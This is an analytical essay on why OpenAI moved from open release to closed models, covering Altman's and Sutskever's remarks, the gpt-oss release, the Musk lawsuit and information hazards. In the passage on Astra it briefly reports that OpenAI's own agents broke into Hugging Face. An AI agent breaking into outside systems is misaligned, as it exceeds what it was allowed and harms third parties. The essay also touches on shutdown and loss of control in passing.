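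In the main text of its reply to Musk, OpenAI ended the quotation there, mid-sentence. In a longer extract that Willison posted, Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". This supports the defence, since Sutskever treats sharing as a means. But it was partly a means of hiring people who could not read the email. A private understanding between founders can show what they intended, and may well matter in a lawsuit between them, but it doesn't change what they had told everyone else.

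If OpenAI's aim was broad benefit, it had good reason to change its methods once computing power became the scarce resource. Brockman said in 2026 that ChatGPT had a billion users and that about 300 million people asked it health questions each week. Someone who wants to understand a blood test will probably get more from a free ChatGPT account than from a model's weights, and far more than from a research paper.

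The defence does not address the founders' other aim, which was to keep any one company from controlling AI. If Google had built an AI smarter than any person in 2015, kept the weights, and given everyone in the world a free account, it would have shared access and benefits, and done so safely if its monitoring was good. Google would then have met the standard in Altman's footnote for what OpenAI set out to do, yet this is very nearly what the founders started OpenAI to prevent. A profile of them reproduced on cur.at describes their goal as a laboratory outside the control "not only of Google, but of anyone else". In an early interview about OpenAI hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, the speaker worried about a large commercial company getting far ahead of everyone else, or even holding "a monopoly over the research".

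Altman may have cared less about this than his public remarks suggested. In May 2015, months before the launch, he wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If OpenAI is a better owner than Google, then access on OpenAI's terms is fine. But the case for openness that Altman made to Levy was meant to work without anyone picking a trustworthy owner, and he said then that nobody had a good way to pick one.

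Altman's formula keeps the founders' aim of broad benefit but gives up the aim that had made openness seem necessary. Calling the result "open" changes the meaning of the word. The change may still be justified, because giving out weights may be worse than leaving one company in control. But anyone who defends it this way should say that the company gave up a protection against concentrated power in exchange for one against misuse. Altman's footnote mentions only what people would still receive.

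### Control without ownership

Elsewhere in the essay, Altman tried to address control, writing that people should widely and fairly share the benefits of AGI, access to it, and its governance. The footnote mentions benefits and access but omits governance, which would address the founders' fear. If outsiders had a real say in how OpenAI ran its models, they could do without copies of their own.

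Altman cited several checks of this kind. OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, its nonprofit could override commercial interests, and he thought companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. Brockman told Axios that society should set broad limits on what AI may do, in some "democratically legitimate way", and that users should be able to customize it within those limits. His proposal addresses the worry that a few people would have the power both to create AGI and to "determine its values", which the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) had called justified in *Clopen AI*.

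These proposals offer more protection than a promise to be careful. But they all depended on OpenAI to carry them out, and a company can change its own structure. Open weights are a cruder protection and also help bad actors, but nobody can take them back after a change of management.

Brockman's most recent remarks also leave control with OpenAI. He told Stratechery that it was "very important" that hacking ability like Astra's was not "being locked up forever in a small number of labs", and that OpenAI's mission includes a broad distribution of power. He expects attackers to get such abilities eventually, and he wants defenders to have them first, during what he calls the "Defender's Window". With an API, a developer can offer a model to hospitals and power companies before offering it to everyone, which it could not do with published weights. This is a sensible use of an API, though it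 lets OpenAI decide who counts as a defender.

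## Altman's later view: OpenAI had become too closed

### The Reddit answer

On Friday 31 January 2025, Altman and five other OpenAI leaders took questions from the public on Reddit. One user asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" Altman replied that they were discussing it and wrote, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy", but that not everyone at the company shared his view and that it was "not our current highest priority". Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, wrote that OpenAI had released models before and was considering releasing more, but had made no final decision, according to *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History” Regarding Open Source* (Sherrer, 2025).

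The user had asked only for some weights and some research. Altman said OpenAI was discussing both, but the strategy he wanted to change was the one for "open source", and Weil wrote only about models. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), an AFP report, presented the remark as being about openness in how OpenAI's technology works, which is a broader admission than the one Altman made.

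DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1 less than two weeks earlier. The model works through a problem in steps before it answers, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the United States. Another user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. Altman called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would produce better ones, "but we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years".

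Altman credited R1 by name with changing his mind only about how much of their reasoning OpenAI's models should show users. Weil said the company would still have to weigh users' interests against the risk that competitors would use the reasoning to copy its technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*.

As in 2023, Altman didn't explain why OpenAI had been wrong. "On the wrong side of history" can mean that someone behaved badly, or just that they backed the losing side. R1's success was evidence that open models would do well whether or not OpenAI took part, but not that OpenAI had wronged anyone by not releasing its weights. Altman may have been predicting that open models would succeed, though most retellings treat his remark as an admission of wrongdoing.

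### The gpt-oss models

In March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, but the company postponed the release twice. He explained the second delay in July, writing that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", according to a report reposted as Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). Brockman and Sutskever had used the same point to argue for caution, but Altman had decided that some models were worth the risk. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, after further safety tests.

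Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one came close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model the company was then selling, on core reasoning tests. In a newsletter the same day, *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), OpenAI said it believed the two were "the best and most usable open models in the world".

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Open weights and AI for all*. One, which Brockman also gave, was that open weights suit institutions that can't send their data out of the country or to another company's servers. OpenAI also wanted the next generation of AI infrastructure to run on "democratic rails", meaning models "rooted in openness, intellectual freedom, and broad access".

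The practical reason was just as good in 2023, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited. The political reason explains the timing better. In 2023 and 2024 the best-known open-weight language models came from Meta, an American company, but after R1 the worry was that developers everywhere would build on Chinese ones. Still, "rails" exaggerates how much a model's maker controls. A German firm that runs R1 on its own servers sends nothing to China, and it can retrain the model if it dislikes the answers. DeepSeek would influence the firm through whatever tendencies the model retains, such as avoiding certain subjects, and through the firm getting used to DeepSeek's tools.

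OpenAI also had commercial reasons to become more open. Fortune (2025) reported in April that a narrowing performance gap had made it harder for OpenAI to justify staying entirely closed. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, said in the article that value was shifting from the models to the applications and systems that businesses build around them. If he was right, OpenAI had less to lose by giving away a model than it once did, and might win customers by doing so.

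A year later TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* still counted only the two gpt-oss models as OpenAI's open-weight releases, omitting older ones such as GPT-2 and Whisper. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a more capable open-weight language model by late 2026. Frontier Voices, an unsigned compilation of quotations, reports that Altman worried in India in February 2026 that the United States was falling behind on open source and said "we should do more". If the quotation is accurate, he was still dissatisfied a year after the Reddit answer. He had said in that answer that open source was not a high priority, and OpenAI's record since then is consistent with that.

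### Liberty, misuse and concentrated power

Altman's concern about concentrated power has varied. In September 2025 Tucker Carlson asked him whether AI would concentrate power radically, and he answered, "It looks like not." He said he "used to be very worried about that", but huge numbers of people were now becoming more capable by using ChatGPT and other chatbots, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript* of the interview. By February 2026 he was arguing that advanced AI controlled by a single company or nation could create long-term global risks, and that democratization was the safest path, according to the summary of his remarks in Business Today's *AI For All*. In June, OpenAI listed "Democratization" first among the principles in its public policy agenda (2026).

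That summer he told the podcast *Relentless* that the current fight was between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). In October he told Politico's newsletter *Decoded* that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for "people having the agency". He said he would refuse a trade that guaranteed no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. The Business Times published these remarks in a Reuters report, *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*.

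Across these interviews, Altman builds on the argument he made to Levy in 2015, that wide use of AI with some misuse is safer than control by one company or country. He now adds that society will become more resilient as it learns. He also argues that authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench themselves, so the United States and its allies should build it and spread its benefits. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, traces this last argument to an article Altman wrote for the Washington Post in 2024.

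The argument about liberty does not depend on the argument about authoritarian governments, and the two can support opposite policies. If China stopped developing AI, people who distrust a single American company would have as much reason as before to want AI spread widely. Someone who cared only about staying ahead of China might want American laboratories to keep their best work secret.

Altman overstated the case for liberty on *Relentless*, where he said that trading liberty for safety had been "a long-term net loss" every time humanity had done it. Countries require pilots to hold licences and restrict who can buy explosives, and few people count these as losses. Altman himself makes exceptions. He told Politico that he would not "accept really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. On a visit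 to Congress in July 2026, he said he was open to mandatory testing of models before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot", according to a reporter's notes that thezvi quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*.

Altman's position, as in 2015, is to accept harms that society can repair and avoid those it can't. This is a reasonable place to draw the line. Society can mostly recover from hacks and scams, and loss of control is a catastrophe that need not involve misuse. The hardest case for open weights is misuse that causes a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using a downloaded model to start a pandemic. By Altman's rule, a developer should presumably not release the weights of a model that made this much easier, but he didn't discuss that case in the reported parts of the interview.

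It is also unclear how much of this is an argument for open weights. Altman told Carlson that the number of people using chatbots was evidence that power was not becoming concentrated. He told Politico that the technology had to be democratized, by which he meant that people should be able to use it and have a say in its future, according to Exame's *Altman diz que o mundo deve aceitar 'coisas ruins' da IA* (2026). He also told the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani, "I believe in pluralism", and that several AI companies with different approaches would be better for society than one dominant company, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*.

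OpenAI could satisfy most of this without releasing any weights, by competing with a few other companies to sell access to everyone. Altman's talk of liberty is therefore weak evidence that he wants OpenAI to release more models. The Reddit answer and the release of gpt-oss are better evidence.

Altman told Politico that he understood, but rejected, the view that AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and hand out the benefits. That view is also an easy one to reject, and Exame pointed out that it was Altman's own description, not something his rival Anthropic had said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for more government regulation, which is compatible with wanting several laboratories. Rejecting a monopoly doesn't settle how strictly governments should regulate AI companies or which models those companies should release.

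Shamani asked Altman why so many of OpenAI's founders and executives had left to start competitors. According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales "solo confían en sí mismos"* (2026), he answered that people come to trust only themselves with the technology. He said they think the other person's approach is bad and so feel they can't let power concentrate in that person's hands. Altman and Musk may have felt the same way about Larry Page in 2015.

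### Dean Ball's posts and disagreement inside OpenAI

Altman didn't name the colleagues who disagreed with him in January 2025. Sutskever wasn't one of them, since he had left the company eight months earlier. In July 2026, someone who had just joined gave the clearest public sign of different views inside the company.

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on emerging technology in 2025, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called "Strategic Futures" (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights it published eleven days later. The day after the launch, Ball wrote on X that Kimi K3 seemed about as good in his coding sessions as the best public models of early 2026. He didn't think Moonshot could have achieved this just by distillation (training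 a model on another model's outputs). He was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed companies to release models this good.

Ball's posts drew attention because of where he now worked. Dellinger (2026) reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Ball had called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". For example, two members of Congress proposed a law that month requiring large AI companies to be able to shut their models down in an emergency, but thezvi pointed out that nobody could do this to a model whose weights are public. Altman had told *Relentless* that the danger was authoritarian control, whereas Ball seemed more worried that nobody would have control.

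Altman and Ball may disagree less than that suggests. Ball also wrote that he "might be fine with" open weights at Kimi K3's level of "marginal risk", meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Altman told Politico that he would concentrate restrictions and tests on the most advanced models and would not support licensing for models one or two generations behind. If Kimi K3 was about as good as the best models of a few months earlier, both men could have accepted its release and still worried about the next one.

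Ball had been at OpenAI for about a month and was posting under his own name, so his posts are weak evidence of what the company thought. OpenAI signed an industry letter against restrictions on open-weight models later in July, and Altman told reporters in Congress that open source was an "important part of the ecosystem". The posts do show that OpenAI had hired a senior employee who was willing to say publicly that open release worried him. They don't show which people Altman had in mind in 2025, because Ball had not yet joined the company.

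### Do the two admissions contradict each other?

In February 2023 Altman said OpenAI had been wrong to think that it should release everything. In January 2025 he said, in effect, that it had been wrong to release so little. These are compatible, because there is a great deal of room between everything and almost nothing. He didn't say in 2023 that OpenAI should stop releasing models, and he didn't say in 2025 that the founders had been right. (Sutskever's "flat out, we were wrong" is harder to square with the Reddit answer, but two people who disagree are not one person contradicting himself.)

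Altman's wording supports this reading well. In the 2023 footnote, he wrote about "original thinking" and the plan to "release everything", while the Reddit user asked about "some" weights and "some" research. Altman may also have been admitting that OpenAI was slow to release the "exciting things" he had promised in the footnote.

Altman meant more than that OpenAI had been slow, because he said it needed a different strategy. In 2023 he had favored sharing access and benefits over releasing everything. By 2025 OpenAI was sharing access on an enormous scale, and he still thought the company was on the wrong side of history. So he had come to think that releasing weights achieved something that access did not, either for users or for OpenAI.

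Altman may also have been referring to models of different capability in the two remarks. He could have thought OpenAI was wrong both to plan to release AGI and to withhold much weaker models. This reading fits OpenAI's later release of gpt-oss in the same month that it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. It also fits Altman's remarks to Politico about concentrating restrictions on the most advanced models. But he did not mention capability in either the 2023 footnote or the Reddit answer, so this reading remains a guess about what he meant at the time.

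If Altman does think this way, he draws the line differently from Sutskever. Sutskever thought open release becomes irresponsible above a certain level of capability, whereas Altman's remark about licensing concerned a model's distance from the frontier, which grows as newer models appear. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and some model can help its users attack power grids. If the government exempted models two generations behind, it would stop restricting this one after a year, even if the model was as dangerous as before. Sutskever would presumably keep it closed until the power companies had fixed their defences. The two rules give the same result only if society adapts about as fast as models fall behind the frontier. Altman does expect society to build up resilience, but he gave no reason to think it would do so that quickly. He was also talking about what governments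 should license, and he may want OpenAI to be stricter with its own weights.

Finally, OpenAI's competitive position had changed. When Altman wrote the footnote, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-4, and releasing its best model for free would have given rivals something they couldn't yet build. By January 2025, DeepSeek was giving away a model that, by Altman's own account, was good enough to shrink OpenAI's lead. Withholding a somewhat weaker model no longer denied rivals much, and people who wanted open weights had to use another developer's. Altman had already considered the competitive effects of open release in 2022, when he emailed the board proposing to release a model to discourage other developers.

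Given the timing, this is probably part of the explanation, but it is an inference. Altman discussed DeepSeek elsewhere in the Reddit session and didn't mention it, or competition, in his answer about weights. Competition could also have changed his mind for reasons that weren't selfish. Once anyone can download R1, an OpenAI model of similar ability is less useful to someone planning misuse, so the safety case for withholding that model becomes weaker too. The release of gpt-oss doesn't show which reason mattered more, because a company worried mainly about either rivals or misuse could have released a model about as good as o4-mini and kept GPT-5's weights private.

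## Whether OpenAI's conduct shows safety or competition as the reason

### The critics' case

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published many test results but almost nothing about how it had made the model. In the technical report, which Vincent quotes, OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such large models as its reasons for not describing the model's architecture or size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data or the training method.

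Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI wrote on Twitter that people could now "call it shut on 'Open' AI". He complained that OpenAI had proudly declared in a 98-page paper that it was disclosing nothing about its training data. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI and created an open-source tool for training models, was more sympathetic. "You have every right to do that as a company," he said, but he thought OpenAI was setting a "bad precedent". He was sure GPT-4 would go wrong, since such models already gave people false information, and asked how ethical researchers were supposed to suggest solutions.

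Other critics said the secrecy made it harder to replicate OpenAI's work. Without the method, another lab couldn't build the model to check whether it performed as OpenAI reported. Outsiders also couldn't fully check the test scores. If some of the test questions were in the training data, GPT-4 might have memorized the answers, and only someone with access to the data could find out.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took the complaint further with a parody in which OpenAI announces GPT-7, a superintelligence, and declines to explain how it works because "it's competitive out there". The company lets nobody verify the claim, keeps the system locked up "unless you pay", and asks the public to have faith in its guardrails. The newsletter's author accepted that a private company may choose profit. He attributed the anger to OpenAI having won its early supporters by promising to be different,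 and to its leaders still acting as if they had "the moral high ground".

These critics charged that OpenAI closed GPT-4 mainly for commercial reasons, and that it talked about safety to make a commercial choice look responsible. Sutskever conceded the first charge to The Verge that same week. His concession doesn't prove the second and, if anything, counts against it. A better test is whether OpenAI's conduct over the years fits a concern about harm or about rivals.

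### What each motive predicts

A company that cared only about safety would withhold whatever helps people do harm and share whatever helps others prevent it, even if a competitor benefited. One that cared only about competition would withhold whatever helps its rivals, harmful or not, and would give something away only when it would lose little by doing so or when doing so would hurt a rival.

A company motivated by safety and one motivated by competition would both keep the weights of their best model private. If they are equally likely to do so, OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4's weights private isn't evidence for either motive. The useful evidence comes from decisions where the two would act differently. A list of the books in a training set is harmless but useful to rivals, so only the competitive company has a reason to hide it. Help with hacking is dangerous, but customers would pay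 for it, so only the safety-minded company has a reason to refuse. A method for making a model refuse dangerous requests would help both defenders and rivals, so the safety-minded company would publish it and the competitive one would keep it secret.

It is harder to say what each company would do with instructions for building a powerful model. A company worried about its market might keep them from rivals, and a safety-minded company might keep them from reckless developers, some of whom may be rivals. But the safety-minded company would have little reason to keep them from an independent auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement, or from a competitor it considered careful. To a company worried about its market, a careful competitor is as much of a threat as a careless one, so it matters whom OpenAI withheld information from, as well as what it withheld.

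Fear of copyright claims is another possible motive besides safety and competition. Vincent noted that by March 2023 artists and the picture agency Getty Images were already suing makers of AI image generators over their training data. A company that feared such claims would hide its data even if it had no rivals and its models were harmless.

### The release decisions

The table sets OpenAI's main decisions beside the reasons that the company or its executives gave for them.

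| Decision | What OpenAI withheld | Reason given | Motive that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Weights of the full-sized model, until November | OpenAI didn't know what people would do with it and wanted "a dry run" at not sharing (Brockman) | Safety |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Weights | Income for research, the cost of running the model, and control over misuse | Both |
| Whisper (2022) | The training audio, but not the weights | "Training data is technology" (Sutskever in 2023, on OpenAI's data in general, to Vincent) | Competition, or fear of lawsuits |
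| GPT-4 (2023) | Weights, size, design, hardware, data and training method | Competition and safety (the technical report) | Both, but mainly competition |
| Reasoning models such as o1 (2024) | Part of the reasoning that the model goes through before it answers | Competitors could use it to copy the technology (Weil in 2025) | Competition |
| gpt-oss (2025) | The data and methods behind OpenAI's most advanced models, but not the gpt-oss weights | For delaying the weights: nobody can take them back (Altman) | Safety for the delay, competition for the methods |
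| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Its architecture, and some of its hacking ability | For the hacking ability: defenders should have it first (Brockman) | Safety for the hacking ability, competition for the architecture |

The handling of GPT-2 is the hardest of these to explain commercially. OpenAI had nothing to sell until June 2020, and if it had been protecting a future product, it would have had little reason to release the full weights in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. Holding the model back could still have helped OpenAI commercially, because calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. OpenAI also set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and the "norm for how you can not share" that Brockman wanted would be useful to any company that planned to start selling.

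OpenAI clearly had a commercial motive with GPT-3, because its explanation began with its need for income. A company using safety to hide a commercial motive would be unlikely to begin that way. But OpenAI also screened its customers, and a company that only wanted money would presumably have given more people access sooner.

Altman's later plans make it harder to believe that danger was what kept GPT-3 closed. In October 2022, in the email that Willison quotes, he proposed giving away a model about as capable as GPT-3. He must have thought either that such a model was safe enough to give away, in which case OpenAI no longer had a safety reason to withhold GPT-3's own weights, or that hurting competitors was worth the risk, in which case OpenAI was willing to put competition above safety. However, he could have learned a good deal about actual misuse that he didn't know in 2020.

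The GPT-4 report is the most revealing case because OpenAI withheld so many things at once. It gave its two reasons for the whole list without saying which applied to which item. Safety best explains withholding the architecture and training method, since a careless developer with enough chips could use them to build something similar. It is a poor explanation for withholding the training data. Vincent also lists the system's energy costs among the missing information. Those figures would be of little use to someone trying to cause harm, but a rival could use them to estimate how much computing the model had needed.

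OpenAI could have given a reason for each item on the list. If it had written that it was withholding the training method for safety and the dataset for competitive reasons, outsiders could have disputed each claim separately. That would also have partly answered Falcon's question about how researchers could help, because OpenAI could have let a few of them inspect whatever it was withholding only for commercial reasons. It did give some academic institutions access to its systems, but Vincent's article doesn't mention any outsider seeing how OpenAI had trained them.

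The decision about hidden reasoning also points to competition. Weil was worried about copying, and Altman said DeepSeek's R1 had changed his mind about how much to show. A rival's success is a good commercial reason to show users more, but it doesn't make the reasoning any less dangerous if OpenAI had hidden it for safety. A company can have safety reasons for hiding a model's reasoning, since it might include harmful details missing from the final answer, but Weil didn't give that reason in the answer that The Decoder reported.

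OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss and ran more safety tests first, even though it had commercial and political reasons to hurry. This is some evidence that it was concerned about harm, though companies also postpone products because they aren't good enough.

Astra is better evidence of concern about safety. Customers would pay for a very capable hacking tool, so OpenAI loses money by holding some of that ability back from most of them. By then it had other reasons to be careful, because its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face and another such incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. But those reasons still concern harm the model might do, and a company that thought only about its rivals would have sold the ability widely before they could. Brockman also refused to discuss Astra's architecture, as one would expect of any company whose product others want to copy.

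The decisions suggest that competition explains most of OpenAI's secrecy about how it makes its models, while concern about misuse explains more of its limits on who may use them and for what. This supports the critics' first charge much better than their second. OpenAI's safety measures are also weak evidence that safety is the reason for its secrecy about research and data, since the company could have kept the measures and dropped much of the secrecy.

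### Had OpenAI's leaders changed their minds?

Altman and Sutskever both spoke in 2023 as though OpenAI had once meant to share everything and had since realized this was a mistake. Their emails with Musk show that they expected from the beginning to set limits. In June 2015, Altman wrote that there would be "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November, three weeks before the launch, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and employment contracts for researchers that would refer to this rule (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). But the following month he told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

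Sutskever explained the reasoning behind the limits in an email of 2 January 2016. Someone whose name is blacked out had sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay against open-sourcing AI, warning that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He discussed the essay's "hard takeoff" scenario, in which an AI goes very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would therefore make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes".

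In 2016, Sutskever gave a safety reason for closing and a competitive reason for staying open. The other founders also had hiring in mind when they discussed the launch. Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and Musk wrote that its whole point was to attract top talent. OpenAI was competing with Google for a small number of people, and promising them they could publish cost less than matching Google's salaries. Anyone who dismisses the safety reason for OpenAI's secrecy because secrecy was good for business has to be equally suspicious of its early openness.

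Brockman was also ready to tell outsiders about the limits to OpenAI's openness. In March 2016 a fact-checker for WIRED asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that this seemed best in the short term but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology".

OpenAI then put this expectation in the *OpenAI Charter* of April 2018. It said it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI did go on to publish less, but when it withheld details about GPT-4 five years later, the first reason it gave was competition, which the passage in the charter had not mentioned.

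"We were wrong" therefore describes Sutskever's earlier thinking poorly. He had planned to share at first and stop later, and OpenAI did roughly that. Stopping as planned doesn't imply that the early sharing was a mistake. He may have been speaking for the company, whose public promises had gone further than his private plan. He may also have come to think that the open period had lasted too long, but that fits poorly with his calling open-sourcing weaker models a great thing at Stanford.

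The reason for closing changed, and the timing changed with it. The 2016 plan tied secrecy to how close OpenAI was to building very powerful AI. By 2023 Sutskever thought capability was still fairly low, but OpenAI had already become secretive because its work had become valuable. Nothing in the founders' emails and principles described here would have led outsiders to expect this.

### What the trial added

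Several of these people testified in Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026, but openness was only a small part of the case. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit he had supported with $38 million into a business. He asked for up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm and for the removal of both men, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

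Openness came into the case because Musk testified that the open-source mission was among his reasons for giving OpenAI his money, time and reputation, according to the daily courtroom reports in KTVU's *Live updates*. He told the jury that he had wanted the opposite of Google, which he said would be an "open-source nonprofit," according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

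OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk about the emails in which he had answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. Savitt then asked whether xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its chatbot, Grok. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The exchange damaged Musk's claim to have insisted on openness. But it didn't help OpenAI show that it had closed its models for safety, since Musk could be inconsistent whatever OpenAI's motive was.

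Musk also said that in 2020, after OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, he told Altman that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" and suggested changing its name. According to Musk, Altman reassured him that the company was staying on mission. If Musk remembered this correctly, Altman heard the main complaint about OpenAI's name almost three years before the GPT-4 launch made it a common joke.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Brockman testified that the company open-sourced none of its technology while Musk was there but open-sources some today. That would make OpenAI more open after Musk left, the reverse of Musk's story. But the testimony is hard to reconcile with the Charter, which OpenAI published two months after Musk's departure and which says that it was publishing most of its research. Brockman may have meant something narrow by "technology", such as finished products, or KTVU may have shortened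 the exchange.

He also testified that when Musk left to develop AI at Tesla, Musk said shareholders wouldn't like the project and that "it had to be done in secret". In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pointed out that Musk later set up xAI as a for-profit company. She argued that he would have started an open-source nonprofit if he believed AGI belonged in one.

In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or prioritize safety. He said OpenAI's founding charter required both open-sourcing and safety. In Sutskever's view, these duties would eventually conflict, because open-sourcing a powerful enough model would be unsafe. Molo could reply that OpenAI's models were not yet that dangerous, and Sutskever's 2023 remarks would have supported him.

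In its account of the closing arguments, KTVU also reported that OpenAI amended its certificate in 2022 to remove the open-source mission, because being open source would speed up its competitors' progress. The passage is loosely worded, and it isn't clear whether Altman or his lawyers gave this reason. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had removed the mission from its legal documents before Altman wrote that the original thinking was wrong. The reason fits either motive, since a company might not want to help competitors because they would take its customers, or because it thought they would be careless with what they built.

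The jury never heard the main argument for keeping powerful models closed. Before Musk returned to the witness stand on 30 April, the lawyers argued about what the expert witnesses could discuss, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled out "issues of catastrophe or extinction". Her ruling sensibly kept a dispute about a charity from becoming a debate about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but it also meant that nobody in the courtroom could properly test whether open release of very capable AI would be as dangerous as Sutskever thought.

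### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, saying, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away its staff.

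The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises about openness, that it never made any, or that it closed its models for good reasons. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and jurors found that any harm to him came before those dates. OpenAI's most secretive decision, to publish nothing about how it made GPT-4, came later, in March 2023.

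Musk called the result a matter of timing and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult to win. If Musk wins, a court may decide what OpenAI owed its donors. It could do so without deciding why OpenAI stopped sharing, because a company can break a promise for good or selfish reasons.

### The reply to the critics

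OpenAI's defenders can make a good case that safety was not a cover story, because people who want to hide a commercial motive don't usually disclose it, and OpenAI did. The GPT-4 report named competition before safety, and Sutskever ranked it first in two interviews, one of them the day after the launch. The Algorithmic Bridge relied on his own words when it argued that competition was the main reason.

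This defence is weaker for Altman. His February 2023 footnote gave safety as a reason for the change of view on openness but did not mention rivals or income, although he had written the email to his board only four months earlier. A reader who knew only the footnote would have thought too well of how OpenAI made such decisions. Altman may have left out the other reasons without intending to deceive, since this was one footnote in a long essay and OpenAI had published its commercial reasons for the API in 2020.

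Sutskever's argument could still be right even if OpenAI had acted entirely for money, because the argument depends on what models can do and how well society can defend itself. People can judge without trusting OpenAI whether a model that helps someone make a weapon should be available for anyone to download.

The motive matters more when outsiders have to take the company's word. OpenAI cited the "safety implications" of GPT-4 while withholding much of what outsiders would have needed to examine the claim. It gains commercially whenever people accept that a model is too dangerous to share, so its judgment that a model is too dangerous deserves less weight than the same judgment from someone with no commercial interest. Whittlestone's proposal for independent scrutiny addresses this problem. An outside examiner could review the training data and method in confidence and decide whether safety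 required secrecy, without revealing them to OpenAI's rivals.

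## What information-hazard arguments do and do not support

### What makes information hazardous

OpenAI cited the "safety implications" of GPT-4 as a reason for secrecy but didn't say what harm anyone could do with the details it withheld. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described this kind of risk in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

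Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out that something already public is important. Bostrom adds that a demonstration can be valuable information in itself, because people who know that something is possible are more likely to try it and succeed.

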